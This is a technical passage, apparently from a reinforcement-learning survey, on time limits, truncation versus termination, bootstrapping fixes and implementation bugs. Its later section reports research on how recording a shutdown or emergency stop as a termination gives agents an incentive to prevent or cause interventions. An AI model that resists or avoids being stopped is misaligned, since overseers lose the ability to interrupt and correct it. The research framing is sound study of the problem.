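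They tested this on Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem where ordinary bootstrapping is known to diverge. Their 100-step estimates consistently converged. They also trained a network to land a simulated spacecraft, with one set of outputs for each horizon from 1 to 64 steps. It improved more steadily than a DQN, and its performance varied less between runs. Without discounting, the DQN diverged immediately.

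Learning a separate value for each horizon takes one update per horizon at every step. When the agent only needs to predict the return of a fixed policy, it can skip most horizons by adding up several real rewards before it bootstraps. For a horizon of 100 steps, this reduces the work from 100 operations per step to 19. An agent that is improving its policy can't use this shortcut directly, because it needs to know the best action at every horizon in between. But one network can produce the values for all horizons in parallel, as in the spacecraft test.

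These agents had no deadline, and at every step they chose the action that looked best over the longest horizon, which is the receding-horizon control described earlier. An agent with a real deadline 12 steps away has to use the 12-step values, then the 11-step values at the next step, and so on. The learned values can be the same in both cases, so a designer can switch between the two behaviors without retraining.

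If both values are for the same policy, subtracting the nine-step value from the ten-step value gives the reward the agent expects on the tenth step. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) uses fixed-horizon learning to explain a policy's expected outcomes one step at a time. A tester could use such predictions to look for a jump in expected speed or a likely fall just before the time limit.

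Some tasks, such as a course of medical treatment, happen only once, so the agent can't practice over many episodes. Estimating values all the way to the final time may be too slow in these tasks. *Fast Non-Episodic Finite-Horizon RL with K-Step Lookahead Thresholding* describes an algorithm that looks only a few steps ahead and picks actions whose estimated value is above a threshold. The algorithm provably learns much faster than standard methods in this setting.

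### Results on simulated robots

Pardo and colleagues compared PPO with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks, using the same ten random seeds for each version. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, except in Reacher, a robot-arm task with a limit of 50.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent that saw the remaining time did better than the standard agent on several tasks. One was Humanoid, where the standard agent's performance leveled off as more of its episodes reached the time limit.

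Without discounting, the gap was much larger, and the standard agent's performance often collapsed. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that researchers sometimes prefer undiscounted returns when a task has a known endpoint, because discounting favors short-term rewards. Showing the agent how much time is left is therefore most important when returns are undiscounted, the setting that best matches a real deadline.

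The value estimates for InvertedPendulum, in which a cart balances a pole and earns 1 point per step, show why discounting matters so much. The agent with the clock quickly learned the correct curve, which falls as time runs out, while the standard agent slowly learned a constant. With a discount factor of 0.99, the correct value stays between 90 and 100 until about 230 steps before the end, so a constant in that range is nearly right for more than three-quarters of the episode. Without discounting, the correct value falls in a straight line from 1,000 to 1, so any constant is wrong by at least about 500 points at one end of the episode.

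In Hopper with a 300-step limit, the undiscounted agent without a clock sometimes learned to stay in place and collect the point for being upright. The agent with a clock learned to hop forward and finish with the leap described earlier. Both agents were trained with the same reward, but someone who saw only the first might blame its standing still on the point for being upright.

### Why agents without a clock often do well

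Despite these problems, researchers trained agents without showing them the time for years, partly because the best action usually depends on the time only near the end. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026), a physics paper that uses the same mathematics, divides the best policy for a limited period into a phase that doesn't depend on time and a later phase that does. In the shortcut example, an agent that ignores the deadline altogether scores only 3.4 points lower.

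Pardo and colleagues suggest several other explanations. The agent may rarely reach the limit, or rarely see the same state at different times. A low discount factor also reduces the conflict between targets, as in InvertedPendulum.

The state may also contain clues about the time. A robot that runs forward at a steady speed can infer the time from how far it has gone, if that distance is part of its input (Hopper's 11 input numbers don't include it). Agents with memory, such as those with recurrent neural networks, may be able to keep track of the steps themselves. Pardo and colleagues still recommend adding the time directly, because it is simpler and makes the learned policy easier to diagnose. For example, a tester can change only the time input and see whether the agent's action changes.

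For the same reasons, hiding the remaining time from the agent isn't a reliable way to prevent end-of-episode effects. If the limit is always 300 steps, an agent that can count steps or infer the count from its position can learn to leap at step 295. A designer who doesn't want this has to change the objective.

### Policies that follow the clock

A clock can also make an agent rely less on what it observes. If every episode starts in the same position and nothing is random, the best policy can be a fixed list of actions, one for each step. Pardo and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, since such a list may be easier to learn than a policy that responds to the state. But if a robot following the list slips at step 40, it will take the action for step 41 without adjusting for the slip.

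Some designers deliberately make the agent's actions depend on the time step. In *On Time-Indexing as Inductive Bias in Deep RL for Sequential Manipulation Tasks* (2024), a network proposes several actions at once, and the step number determines which one the robot carries out. One set of outputs might control steps 6 to 10 before the next takes over. This gives the agent a preset sequence of skills to learn, but it assumes that each stage of the task takes a predictable amount of time.

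An agent can also develop such a habit by itself. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, study agents whose policies create misleading correlations in their own training data. In one maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same color. Once it always takes one path after green and another after purple, its location reveals which signal it saw, and it can stop using its memory of the signal. When the researchers added ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other, PPO agents could no longer pick the right goal. A clock can cause the same problem. If the agent always follows the same route at the same speed, the step number reveals its location, so it can stop checking where it is.

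More varied training data helped in these experiments. PPO kept its performance on the icy maze when the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones during training. DQN also did well if it stored its last 100,000 steps, but got worse if it stored only the last 10,000. But random actions didn't solve the problem in every maze, and Suau and colleagues say they don't have a complete solution.

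*Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) describes a clear case in robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. In one simulated task, the robot must pick up a cube and place it on a target up to five times, then press a button. Its memory holds 32 time-stamped images spaced evenly over the episode. When the researchers made the robot pause twice for five seconds, it succeeded in 16 of 50 episodes, down from 47. It failed every time the task required two or more repetitions, nearly always because it pressed the button too early. When the researchers kept the pauses out of its memory, it did about as well as before.

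They then changed only the time stamps. When the clock ran 50% too fast, the robot succeeded in 18 episodes and pressed too early in all the others. When the clock ran at half speed, the robot did extra repetitions. The demonstrations had a steady pace, so elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions correctly in 89% of cases, and the robot had little need to learn to count.

Retraining without the time stamps didn't solve the problem. The retrained robot succeeded in only 21 of 50 episodes with pauses, because images from the pauses still took up space in its memory. Adding pauses to the training data didn't solve it either, and made the robot worse at counting. Storing images according to events instead of time recovered at least half of the lost successes without retraining.

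These robots learned by imitation and had no deadline to meet, so their failure rate doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. An agent that earns its reward by completing the task would lose reward for pressing the button early, provided its training included pauses. But the experiment suggests three checks for testers: inserting a pause, speeding up the clock and slowing it down. If the task has a real deadline, the agent should change its behavior when the clock changes, but it shouldn't lose track of what it has already done.

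SB3-Contrib provides another check, a test mode that freezes the clock to show whether the agent has memorized a fixed sequence of actions. The documentation gives the frozen value as 0, but the code sets it to 1, meaning the full time remains. An agent that responds to its surroundings should still do well in the middle of an episode in this mode. A drop in reward near the end is harder to interpret, because the frozen clock also prevents the agent from responding to the deadline.

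### Time limits the agent hasn't seen in training

An agent trained with only one time limit may do badly with another. Both ready-made components can scale time by the episode's own limit, which makes this problem easy to run into. Suppose the shortcut agent trains with a limit of 100 steps and learns to take the shortcut when 7% of the time is left. With a limit of 1,000, it would start 70 steps before the end instead of seven. It would almost certainly crash and earn about 20 points from those 70 steps, compared with 73 for the best policy. If the input is the number of steps left, the agent takes the shortcut at the right time. But for most of the longer episode, the input is larger than any it saw in training, and a neural network may respond to it unpredictably.

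The simplest remedy is to vary the time limit during training and show the agent how much time is left. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) does this for a statistical test in which the agent bets against a hypothesis and must win enough to reject it within a limited number of observations. The researchers trained a single DQN on random limits and many kinds of simulated data so that one policy could handle different limits.

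In *Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Reinke (2020) studied agents whose goal changes between episodes, such as finding the best restaurant one day and the best one within five minutes the next. One of his agents used Harada's method to learn a separate policy for each number of steps. At the start of an episode, it picked the policy whose expected reward and duration best fit the current goal. In a gridworld with nine successive goals, this agent adapted to new goals immediately once it had learned its policies. Q-learning with elapsed time as an input needed about 3,000 episodes to adapt to each goal. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Q-learning, though, because that agent learned its values for every goal from scratch.

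Jia and Chen let a person adjust the robot's countdown while it is working. Their policy receives the remaining time and a "time ratio", which sets how fast the countdown runs. At a ratio of 0.5, the countdown loses half a second for every real second, and the robot moves more slowly and carefully. A penalty for finishing early or late encourages it to keep to the schedule.

On the tightest schedule, the robot finished three real-world tasks 18% to 48% faster than a standard policy. For example, it placed a cube in a box in 3.25 seconds instead of 6.24. Most of this speed came from an earlier stage of training, in which a policy without a clock learned to finish as fast as possible and the final policy learned to copy it. The clock let one policy work at different speeds.

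Jia and Chen also found that showing the robot the time and rewarding it for finishing on schedule wasn't enough. A robot with time to spare could wait for most of the episode, rush at the end and still finish exactly on time. To prevent this, they limited how much the robot could jostle the objects it was handling, and made the limit stricter when it had more time.

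## Continuing the value estimate past a training cut-off

If a time limit is only a training convenience, the agent has no deadline to plan for, so the right fix is to change the value estimate rather than show the agent the time remaining.

### The cost of a false ending

The standing hopper, which earns 1 point per step, has a true value of 100 at γ = 0.99. Earlier, its estimate settled at about 91 when the software treated a 1,000-step limit as a termination. With a limit of T steps, the episode seems to stop at random with probability 1/T, so the estimate settles where

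V = 1 + 0.99 × (1 − 1/T) × V

Shorter limits do far more damage.

| Time limit | Estimate | True value | Discount factor in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91 | 100 | 0.989 |
| 200 | 67 | 100 | 0.985 |
| 50 | 34 | 100 | 0.970 |

The last column shows that false endings work like extra discounting. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect on purpose. After the agent breaks a limit, such as one on speed or force, it continues with a lower probability, which multiplies the discount factor by that probability. A false ending every 50 steps has the same effect unintentionally, so an agent set to γ = 0.99 learns as if γ were 0.97.

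This can change what the agent does. Suppose the hopper could give up 10 points now to earn an extra 0.2 points on every later step. Those later points are worth about 20 points at γ = 0.99, so the hopper should accept. If a 50-step limit is recorded as a termination, they seem to be worth only 6.5 points, which would lead the hopper to refuse.

The damage to the value estimates is uneven if the state contains clues about the time. A robot that can see how far it has traveled may reach some positions only at the very end of an episode. Those positions then look almost worthless, although reaching them is a sign of success.

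With negative rewards, the estimate is too high instead of too low. If an agent loses 1 point per step and never reaches its goal, its true value is −100. Treating a cut-off every 200 steps as a real ending raises the estimate to −67, because the agent appears to stop losing points at each cut-off.

### Deriving the correction

The correction follows from the split used earlier for a capped work session. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards before the cut-off plus γⁿV(s_T), where n is the number of steps left and s_T is the state at the cut-off. For the standing hopper with ten steps left, the two parts are 9.6 and 90.4. Recording the time limit as a termination sets the second part to zero.

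With one step left, the split reduces to the ordinary one-step target, r + γV(s_T). The update should therefore use that target at a time limit too, and omit the next state's value only when the agent reaches a terminal state.

Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. The Farama Foundation shows that the code change can be as small as multiplying the next state's value by (1 − terminated) instead of (1 − done).

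If the hopper falls on exactly the 1,000th step, "terminated" and "truncated" can both be true. The fall should take precedence, because a robot on the ground earns no further reward. A mask that uses only "terminated" handles this case correctly, but code that bootstraps whenever "truncated" is true does not.

When the value estimate continues past the cut-off, the agent's input shouldn't include the remaining time. Each episode's last step would lead to a state with zero steps left, and no step starts from such a state, so training would never correct its value estimate. The last update of every episode would still depend on that estimate.

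The method works for any stop that isn't part of the task. Pardo and colleagues suggest it for training in which episodes start near the goal and then gradually farther away. The software can end an episode once the agent reaches a state it has already learned well, and use that state's estimated value in place of the remaining rewards. The choice between continuing the value estimate and treating the stop as a true ending also arises when a token limit cuts off a language model's answer, or when a person stops a robot. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) records a person's stop as a truncation.

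### The change to generalized advantage estimation

PPO needs to know how much better each action turned out than the value estimate predicted. It usually calculates this advantage with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which starts from the one-step prediction error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and adds the errors of later steps, shrinking them by a factor of γλ for each step of distance. The setting λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and is often 0.95.

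The calculation runs backward through the data. At the end of every episode, the code has to stop later errors from carrying over, because the next stored step belongs to a new episode. It should set the next state's value to zero only if the episode ended in a termination.

```
carry = 0
for t from the last step back to the first:
    if terminated[t]:
        next_value = 0
    else:
        next_value = V(true_next_state[t])
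    delta = reward[t] + gamma * next_value - V(state[t])
    if terminated[t] or truncated[t]:
        carry = 0
    carry = delta + gamma * lambda * carry
    advantage[t] = carry
    value_target[t] = carry + V(state[t])
```

If the standing hopper's value estimate is correct at 100, the error at the time limit should be 1 + 99 − 100 = 0. Code that treats the limit as a termination instead computes an error of 1 − 100 = −99. It passes 94% of that error back to the previous step, 94% of that amount to the step before, and so on. Ten steps before the limit, the hopper's action still has an advantage of −54, so PPO makes that action less likely even though there was nothing wrong with it.

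An equivalent shortcut is to add the discounted value of the last state to the last reward and then treat the limit as a termination. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports training legged robots with and without bootstrapping at time-outs. The robots could learn without bootstrapping, but using it greatly reduced the error of the value estimates and raised the total reward by about 10% to 20%, on both flat and rough terrain.

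PPO's data can also stop in the middle of an episode, when a segment is full. Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, a library of fast graphics-processor routines for these calculations, sets out separate rules for terminations, truncations and segment edges. In GAE, the value of the state after a segment's last step enters once, through δ. In a related method, the λ-return, it enters in two pieces. For the hopper, with λ = 0.95, the target is

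1 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.95 × 100 = 100

If the code adds the full value in the first piece and still includes the second, the target is 194. When a time limit falls on a segment edge, Zehnder's rule is to treat it as a truncation and drop the second piece, so the value counts only once.

Even correct code can produce noisier advantage estimates for the last steps of an episode than for the rest. GAE averages estimates that use one, two, three or more real rewards before bootstrapping, with less weight on the longer ones. Near the end of the data, the longer estimates don't exist, and the standard calculation gives all their weight to the longest one available. With ten steps left and λ = 0.95, that estimate gets 63% of the total weight.

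Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, spread the weight over all the available estimates, which cuts the share of the longest estimate to 8% in this example. PPO then learned substantially faster in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task where the last actions matter most, when the code used the actual end of each episode. When the code used the fixed limit of 1,000 steps instead, PPO did about as well as before.

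### Where implementations go wrong

Gymnasium reports termination and truncation separately, but learning code can still misuse the two signals. Code can use `done = terminated or truncated` to decide when to reset the environment, but it is wrong to use `done` to mask the next state's value. One symptom of this mistake is that value estimates rise when someone lengthens the time limit, even though the task hasn't changed.

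Automatic resets create another trap. Training software usually runs many copies of an environment at once and resets each copy when its episode ends. Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, describes three ways Gymnasium can do this:

- In next-step mode, the default, the software returns the true last state and resets the environment at the next call, ignoring the agent's action.
- In same-step mode, it resets immediately and returns the first state of the new episode. The true last state is in a separate field, info["final_obs"].
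- In disabled mode, the user's own code does the resetting.

In same-step mode, the returned state belongs to the next episode, so code that bootstraps from it gives a hopper about to fall when time runs out the value of a fresh start. In next-step mode, the returned state is correctly the last state of the old episode, but the reset then looks like a step from the old episode to the new one, and the code has to leave that step out of training. If episodes last 20 steps, as they might early in training, one in every 21 recorded steps is a false step of this kind.

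*The Value of Autoresetting* recommends same-step mode for simplicity and next-step mode for environments that are slow to reset, such as video games. Training code written for one mode doesn't work in another, and not every library uses Gymnasium's default. For example, ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.vector.wrappers.gymnasium* fixes the mode to same-step. Environments should declare their mode in their metadata, so that training code can check it and exit before training starts if it doesn't match.

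Same-step mode can also cause errors when the software rescales the agent's inputs. In Gymnasium 1.1, several components that transform observations don't support this mode because they would miss the last state, which is stored in a separate field. The agent would then estimate that state's value from inputs in the wrong units.

A tiny test environment can catch most of these mistakes before real training begins. Suppose the first step always gives a reward of −50 and leads to a second state, where every step gives a reward of 1. The time limit is 50 steps, γ is 0.99, and there are no terminal states. With a table of values and one-step targets, the estimate for the second state shows how the code handles the time limit.

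| Estimate for the second state | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 100 | The code is correct |
| 33 | It treats the time limit as a termination |
| −1 | It treats the reset as part of the task |

Bootstrapping from the new episode's first state or training on the reset step can produce the last result. In both cases, the agent seems to face a task in which it loses 50 points every 50 steps, forever. Multi-step targets change the two wrong numbers but not the correct one.

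Multi-step targets need their own masks. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) uses targets that add up five rewards before bootstrapping. If time runs out after the second reward, the correct target is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(s_T), which is 100 for the standing hopper. Code that leaves out the last term gets 1.99. Code that discounts the value by γ⁵, as if all five steps had happened, gets 97.1, which is close enough to go unnoticed. Code that keeps adding rewards after the reset mixes two episodes.

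A mask can also be off by one step. In *PPO bug*, a user of the Ray software library reports a suspected case in Ray's PPO code. In a chain of states that ends with a reward of 1, the state two steps before the reward should have a value of γ. The user calculated that the code would give that state a value of 0, apparently because the code applied the termination one step too early.

In a real task, the best general check is to run some test episodes well past the training limit and compare each state's value estimate with the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. With γ = 0.99, about 500 extra steps are enough, because later rewards add less than 1% to the total if the reward is steady. A gap that persists after training suggests a problem with the estimate but doesn't identify the cause.

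### Short training episodes and long tests

Pardo and colleagues trained PPO agents on Hopper and Walker2d in 300-step episodes, then tested them in episodes of up to a million steps. Agents that used partial-episode bootstrapping significantly outperformed standard PPO agents.

The score in this comparison was the discounted sum of rewards, which is a poor measure of endurance. With γ = 0.99 and a steady reward, everything after step 300 contributes only about 5% of the score. The difference between the agents therefore mostly reflects how well they moved in the first few seconds, within the length of a training episode. So the correction matters even if the robot never runs for longer than that.

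A separate result is better evidence of endurance. A hopper trained with partial-episode bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps (1.6 seconds) learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or more than two hours of simulated time. This is possible because hopping is repetitive. A hopper with a steady gait is in much the same state at step 200 as it was a few hops earlier, so training has already covered what comes next.

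"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" also includes a task with no terminations, the Infinite Cube Pusher. The agent controls a ball and earns 1 point each time it pushes a cube onto a target. The target then moves to a new random place. Training episodes were cut off after 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In test episodes of 1,000 steps, PPO with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than standard PPO.

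Rewards are rare in this task, so the agent needs the value estimate to judge which positions lead to points. If the cut-off every 50 steps were treated as a real ending, a position from which the ball could reach the next target in 30 steps would often look worthless, because time would run out first.

### Stored experience

PPO discards its data after each update, so it can calculate the value of the last state just once. Other algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), store old steps in a replay buffer and reuse them many times. SAC's policy and value estimates keep changing while the data stay in the buffer, so a value calculated when the agent took the step would soon be out of date. Sabatini and colleagues, who used SAC to train simulated legged robots, instead stored the true last state and recalculated its value at every update.

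They also narrowed the robots' initial exploration, set tighter bounds on their actions and used the five-step targets described above. With all these changes, SAC matched PPO on seven robots, using unmodified reward functions that had been designed for PPO. The experiments tested the changes together, so it isn't clear how much the handling of time limits contributed.

False endings can also make old data misleading. Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, warned that a replay buffer that is too large can badly hurt learning. Pardo and colleagues repeated one of their early experiments, in which a Q-learning agent has to cross a gridworld from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Each step costs 1 point and the limit is 200 steps. (The paper's text describes the task as undiscounted, while a caption gives γ = 0.99.)

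As in the original experiment, performance got worse quickly as the replay buffer grew. But when the researchers bootstrapped at the time limit, the agent learned much faster and buffer size made almost no difference.

The negative rewards help explain this. Without discounting, a cell 30 steps from the goal has a true value of −30, but if time runs out on a step from that cell, the false target is −1. An untrained agent wanders and times out in many cells, and a large buffer keeps these timeout transitions, with their false targets, long after the agent has stopped wandering.

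In their revised paper, Zhang and Sutton thank three of the researchers for pointing out the error. They now bootstrap at time limits and set the limits high enough that episodes rarely reach them, such as 5,000 steps for the gridworld. Buffer size still affected learning. Neural-network agents learned the gridworld quickly with a buffer of 10,000 steps, but never found the best solution with 100,000 or a million. Agents that used a table of values learned more slowly as buffer size increased from 100 to 100,000 steps.

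The false endings therefore seem to have exaggerated a real problem with large buffers, where a new step can go unused for a long time. When Zhang and Sutton included the newest step in every update, agents with large buffers learned the gridworld much faster. The two papers differ on how much buffer size matters after the correction, but their curves aren't directly comparable, because one plots performance against training steps and the other against episodes.

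### When the last estimate is unreliable

Partial-episode bootstrapping replaces the missing rewards with a prediction made from the last state, so that prediction needs to be good. Suppose a robot always starts at the same end of a long corridor and the software resets it after 50 steps. It never acts from the farthest point it reaches, so training never corrects the estimate there, and the robot never sees the rest of the corridor. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states enough to cover the places that an agent can't reach in a short episode.

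The same applies to slow changes. If a motor overheats after ten minutes, an agent trained in two-second episodes will never encounter the overheating unless some episodes start with a hot motor. The million-step hopper doesn't rule out this problem, because nothing in its simulation wears out.

Discounting limits how far a bad estimate spreads. At γ = 0.99, an error of 20 points at the cut-off shifts the target for a state 100 steps earlier by about 7 points. Without discounting, the error doesn't shrink at all, and in a task that never terminates, the estimates can also grow without limit. The standing hopper's target would always be 1 point above its current estimate, so the estimate would keep rising.

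If there is no reliable estimate yet, the designer can let episodes run longer instead. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, needed returns to train a value network from scratch, before PPO began. They let a policy that had learned by imitation run past the normal limit until the missing rewards were too small to matter. If no reward is larger than R and the designer accepts an error of ε, the number of extra steps is

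ln(ε(1 − γ)/R) / ln γ

rounded up. With rewards of at most 1 point and γ = 0.99, keeping the error below 1 point takes 459 extra steps. With γ = 0.999, values can reach 1,000, and keeping the error below 10 points (again 1% of the maximum) takes 4,603.

Across 15 simulated tasks, agents trained with this extension needed 10.4% fewer total steps to reach the target performance. The extension only works if the environment can continue past its normal limit, which may be impractical on a physical robot.

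Similar errors occur when people evaluate trained robots from recordings. A robot that drops a bowl, picks it up again and runs out of time may have been seconds from success. In *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026) point out that counting every time-out as a failure makes such robots look worse than they are.

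The method estimates how close each recorded state is to success. It first learns from the successful episodes, where the number of steps to the goal is known, then uses those estimates to correct the timed-out episodes. If a state in a timed-out episode closely resembles one from a successful episode, that state and the ones before it get a better value. Timed-out episodes with no such state still count as failures.

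The researchers tested this on a simulated robot placing a bowl on a plate, another fitting a square nut onto a peg, and recordings of a person folding cloth by remote control. In all three, the method was better than the alternatives at recognizing when success was within reach. On the cloth task, it scored more than twice as high as the next best method. It helped less with the nut, because the robot couldn't recover after dropping it.

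However, the method was consistently the worst at recognizing hopeless states in timed-out episodes. Some failures look much like successes, especially when the camera image contains few useful details, and the method rates them too highly. Part of this weakness may come from the test, which treats a low rating as correct for every moment of a timed-out episode, even if the robot would have succeeded with more time.

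Someone who only needs a success rate can avoid these estimates by reporting time-outs separately from failures and rerunning a sample of the timed-out trials with a longer limit.

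## Recording interruptions and crashes correctly

When a robot stops because a person presses a button or because it crashes, the training software has to record the stop as a termination or a truncation. A termination sets all later reward to zero, so the label alone can give the agent a reason to avoid the stop or to cause it. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) state in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that if a shutdown means a return of 0, the agent can gain by preventing or causing it, unless it expects exactly zero reward from continuing.

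### How a label becomes an incentive

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step and γ = 0.99. If a person stops the robot and the software records a termination, that label subtracts 99 points from the robot's expected discounted return. The robot then learns to avoid whatever gets it stopped, even though the reward function contains no penalty for stopping.

Now suppose the robot loses 1 point per step until it finishes a job 50 steps away, which earns it 50 points. Finishing gives a discounted total of about −9, while falling over on the next step gives −1, so the robot does better by falling. The reward for the job would have to exceed 63 points to make finishing the better choice.

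Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, tested this on a simulated cart that balances two linked poles. The original rewards were positive, and in a second version he subtracted 10 points from each, which made them all negative. With the value after a termination set to zero, as is usual, a PPO-based agent scored 5,501 on average in the first version and 36 in the second. A SAC-based agent's score fell from 8,662 to about the same level.

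The subtraction leaves the best policy unchanged only if the agent can't affect how long the episode lasts. Kobayashi writes that it shouldn't change the best policy in theory, but here the agent loses points for every extra step of balancing, so the best policy under the new rewards is to drop the poles quickly.

He saw the same behavior in a physical robot, a chain of five joints that hung from a bar and had to learn to swing. All its rewards were negative, and an episode ended in failure if a motor drew more than 1 ampere. Because the value after failure was set to zero, the robot learned to fail as fast as possible.

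Some designers add a reward for survival to prevent this. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) describes one that, at the start of training, keeps a walking robot from trying to end the episode early. A large survival reward can make staying upright more attractive than doing the task.

### The same bias in imitation learning

An agent that learns from demonstrations often has to learn its reward function too. In one common method, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent gets more reward for steps that look like the expert's. One popular reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. If the software sets the reward after an episode ends to zero, the first formula favors long episodes and the second favors short ones, whatever the expert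 did.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows the problem in an environment with three states. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An agent could instead return from the second state to the first and repeat the trip before finishing. With the positive formula, the rewards are about 0.30 for the first move, 0.48 for the move to the goal and almost nothing for the step back. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route is worth 0.77 and the detour 1.06, so the agent chooses the detour.

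They also trained a hopper with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so every action earned the same positive reward. The hopper still reached about 1,000 points, a third of the expert's score, because falling ended the reward. This comparison is worth running when evaluating any learned reward function, since a good score may come mostly from the way the episode ends.

Kostrikov and colleagues fix the problem with an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for this state from the demonstrations, as it does for any other state. If that reward is rₐ, the ending adds γrₐ/(1 − γ) to the return instead of zero. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block quickly. With 600 human demonstrations and the positive formula, the arm failed completely without the learned ending reward but learned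 quickly with it.

Later work repeatedly encountered the same bias. *LS-IQ* (2023) corrects a newer imitation method that assumed absorbing states have a value of zero. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends comparing algorithms on fixed-length episodes, which prevents the agent from controlling when an episode ends.

*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes robots that "stay alive" to collect positive rewards and never complete the task. It solves this by shifting all rewards below zero, which suits tasks that end only in success. If failure can also end the episode, negative rewards can make failing early score better than succeeding later. In an example from *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025), every state except success carries a penalty of 10, so a run that succeeds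 after six states has a total penalty of 60, while one that fails in its third state has a total of 30.

### Emergency stops in Lunar Lander

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* tests what happens when the label comes from a supervisor's emergency stop. The main experiments use Lunar Lander, with a well-trained policy simulating the human expert. This policy stops the episode when the value of the agent's action is too far below that of the best action.

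The agent starts with a policy learned from demonstrations. Further training gives it a reward of −1 for each emergency stop and 0 for every other step. It also rewards the agent for staying close to its starting policy, since the agent never receives the task's true reward.

In one test, the researchers fixed the added reward at zero, even for emergency stops, so the agent should have kept its starting policy. But when the software recorded each stop as a termination, the agent learned to avoid interventions, and its landing success rate collapsed. An early end cut off everything else the agent could earn, and this loss outweighed the incentive to stay close to the starting policy.

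The researchers therefore recorded emergency stops as truncations. The variable e is 1 if the expert stops the episode and 0 otherwise. For a step that triggers a stop, the target changes from −e to −e + γV(s′), which is the corrected target from the previous section with a penalty added. A stop now lowers the target by exactly 1 point, however much reward the agent expects later. The agent still learns to avoid stops, but the designer controls how strongly it avoids them.

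The agent landed successfully in 99% of test episodes with truncation and with the starting policy as a guide, and in 62% without that guide. When the expert reacted 32 steps late, the guided agent still succeeded 99% of the time, but the one without the guide succeeded only 1% of the time.

The label can't make up for a vague stopping rule. In another test, the expert intervened only if the lander descended too fast near the ground, and the agent without the guide avoided interventions by never landing.

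Labeling a stop as a truncation also doesn't restore the experience the agent missed by being stopped. When the researchers added so many mistaken stops that 99% of good flights would have been interrupted, the guided agent's success rate fell to 61%. These experiments used no human supervisors, and the evidence that performance collapses when stops are labeled as terminations comes only from Lunar Lander, though the explanation for the collapse is general.

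### Collisions that a car can recover from

A car that crashes in a timed race loses time but can keep driving. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast on an indoor track. After a collision, a separate fixed controller backed the car away from the wall, and driving resumed within seconds.

The usual code treats each collision as a termination, which teaches the car that a bump ends all future driving. Honda and colleagues call this a "hidden collision penalty" because it adds to the penalty for fast collisions already in their reward function. Treating the collision as an ordinary truncation understates its effect, because the recovery then seems to take no time.

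ReBound treats the collision and the recovery as one long step. If the recovery takes k steps, the target is

y = r + γᵏ⁺¹V(s_rec)

where s_rec is the state in which the car starts driving again. Suppose driving on from there is worth 26 points and recovery takes 38 steps, the average on one simulated track. With γ = 0.99, the treatments add the following future value to the collision step.

| How the software treats the collision | Future value in the target |
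|---|---|
| Termination | 0 |
| Truncation that ignores recovery time | 25.7 |
| ReBound | 17.6 |

The termination label discards 17.6 points that the car will still earn. If recovery took ten steps, the label would discard 23.3 points. The error grows as the car recovers faster, even though crashes then do less harm.

In simulation, Honda and colleagues applied all three treatments to TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans a few steps ahead and uses a value estimate for the steps beyond that. Test runs ended at the first collision or after 500 steps. The table gives the average return and, in parentheses, the share of runs that ended in a collision.

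| Track | Termination | Truncation | ReBound |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabTrack-Sim | 52.9 (70%) | 11.1 (100%) | 139.7 (3%) |
| MoscowRaceway | 136.3 (87%) | 84.5 (100%) | 234.8 (30%) |
| Oschersleben | 161.9 (73%) | 52.7 (100%) | 220.7 (33%) |

Truncation made the car reckless, as expected. More surprisingly, the car with the largest crash penalty crashed more than the ReBound car. Honda and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the value function. Under the termination label, the value drops almost to zero just before a collision. The network smooths out this drop, so its estimates are least accurate where the car most needs them. Under ReBound, the value drops by only about a third, which is easier to learn.

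These gains depend on both the new target and a second step, in which ReBound subtracts a running average from the rewards to keep long-term value estimates stable. Without that step, the returns were 47.4, 130.6 and 83.9, all lower than with the termination label. With SAC, ReBound raised the return on two tracks but lowered it from 256.5 to 186.8 on Oschersleben.

On the real track, the ReBound car averaged 2.0 meters per second, compared with 1.4 for the car trained with terminations, and its return was 68.3 against 3.9. Each result comes from a single training run. The method also assumes that every collision is recoverable.

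### Algorithms that ignore interruptions

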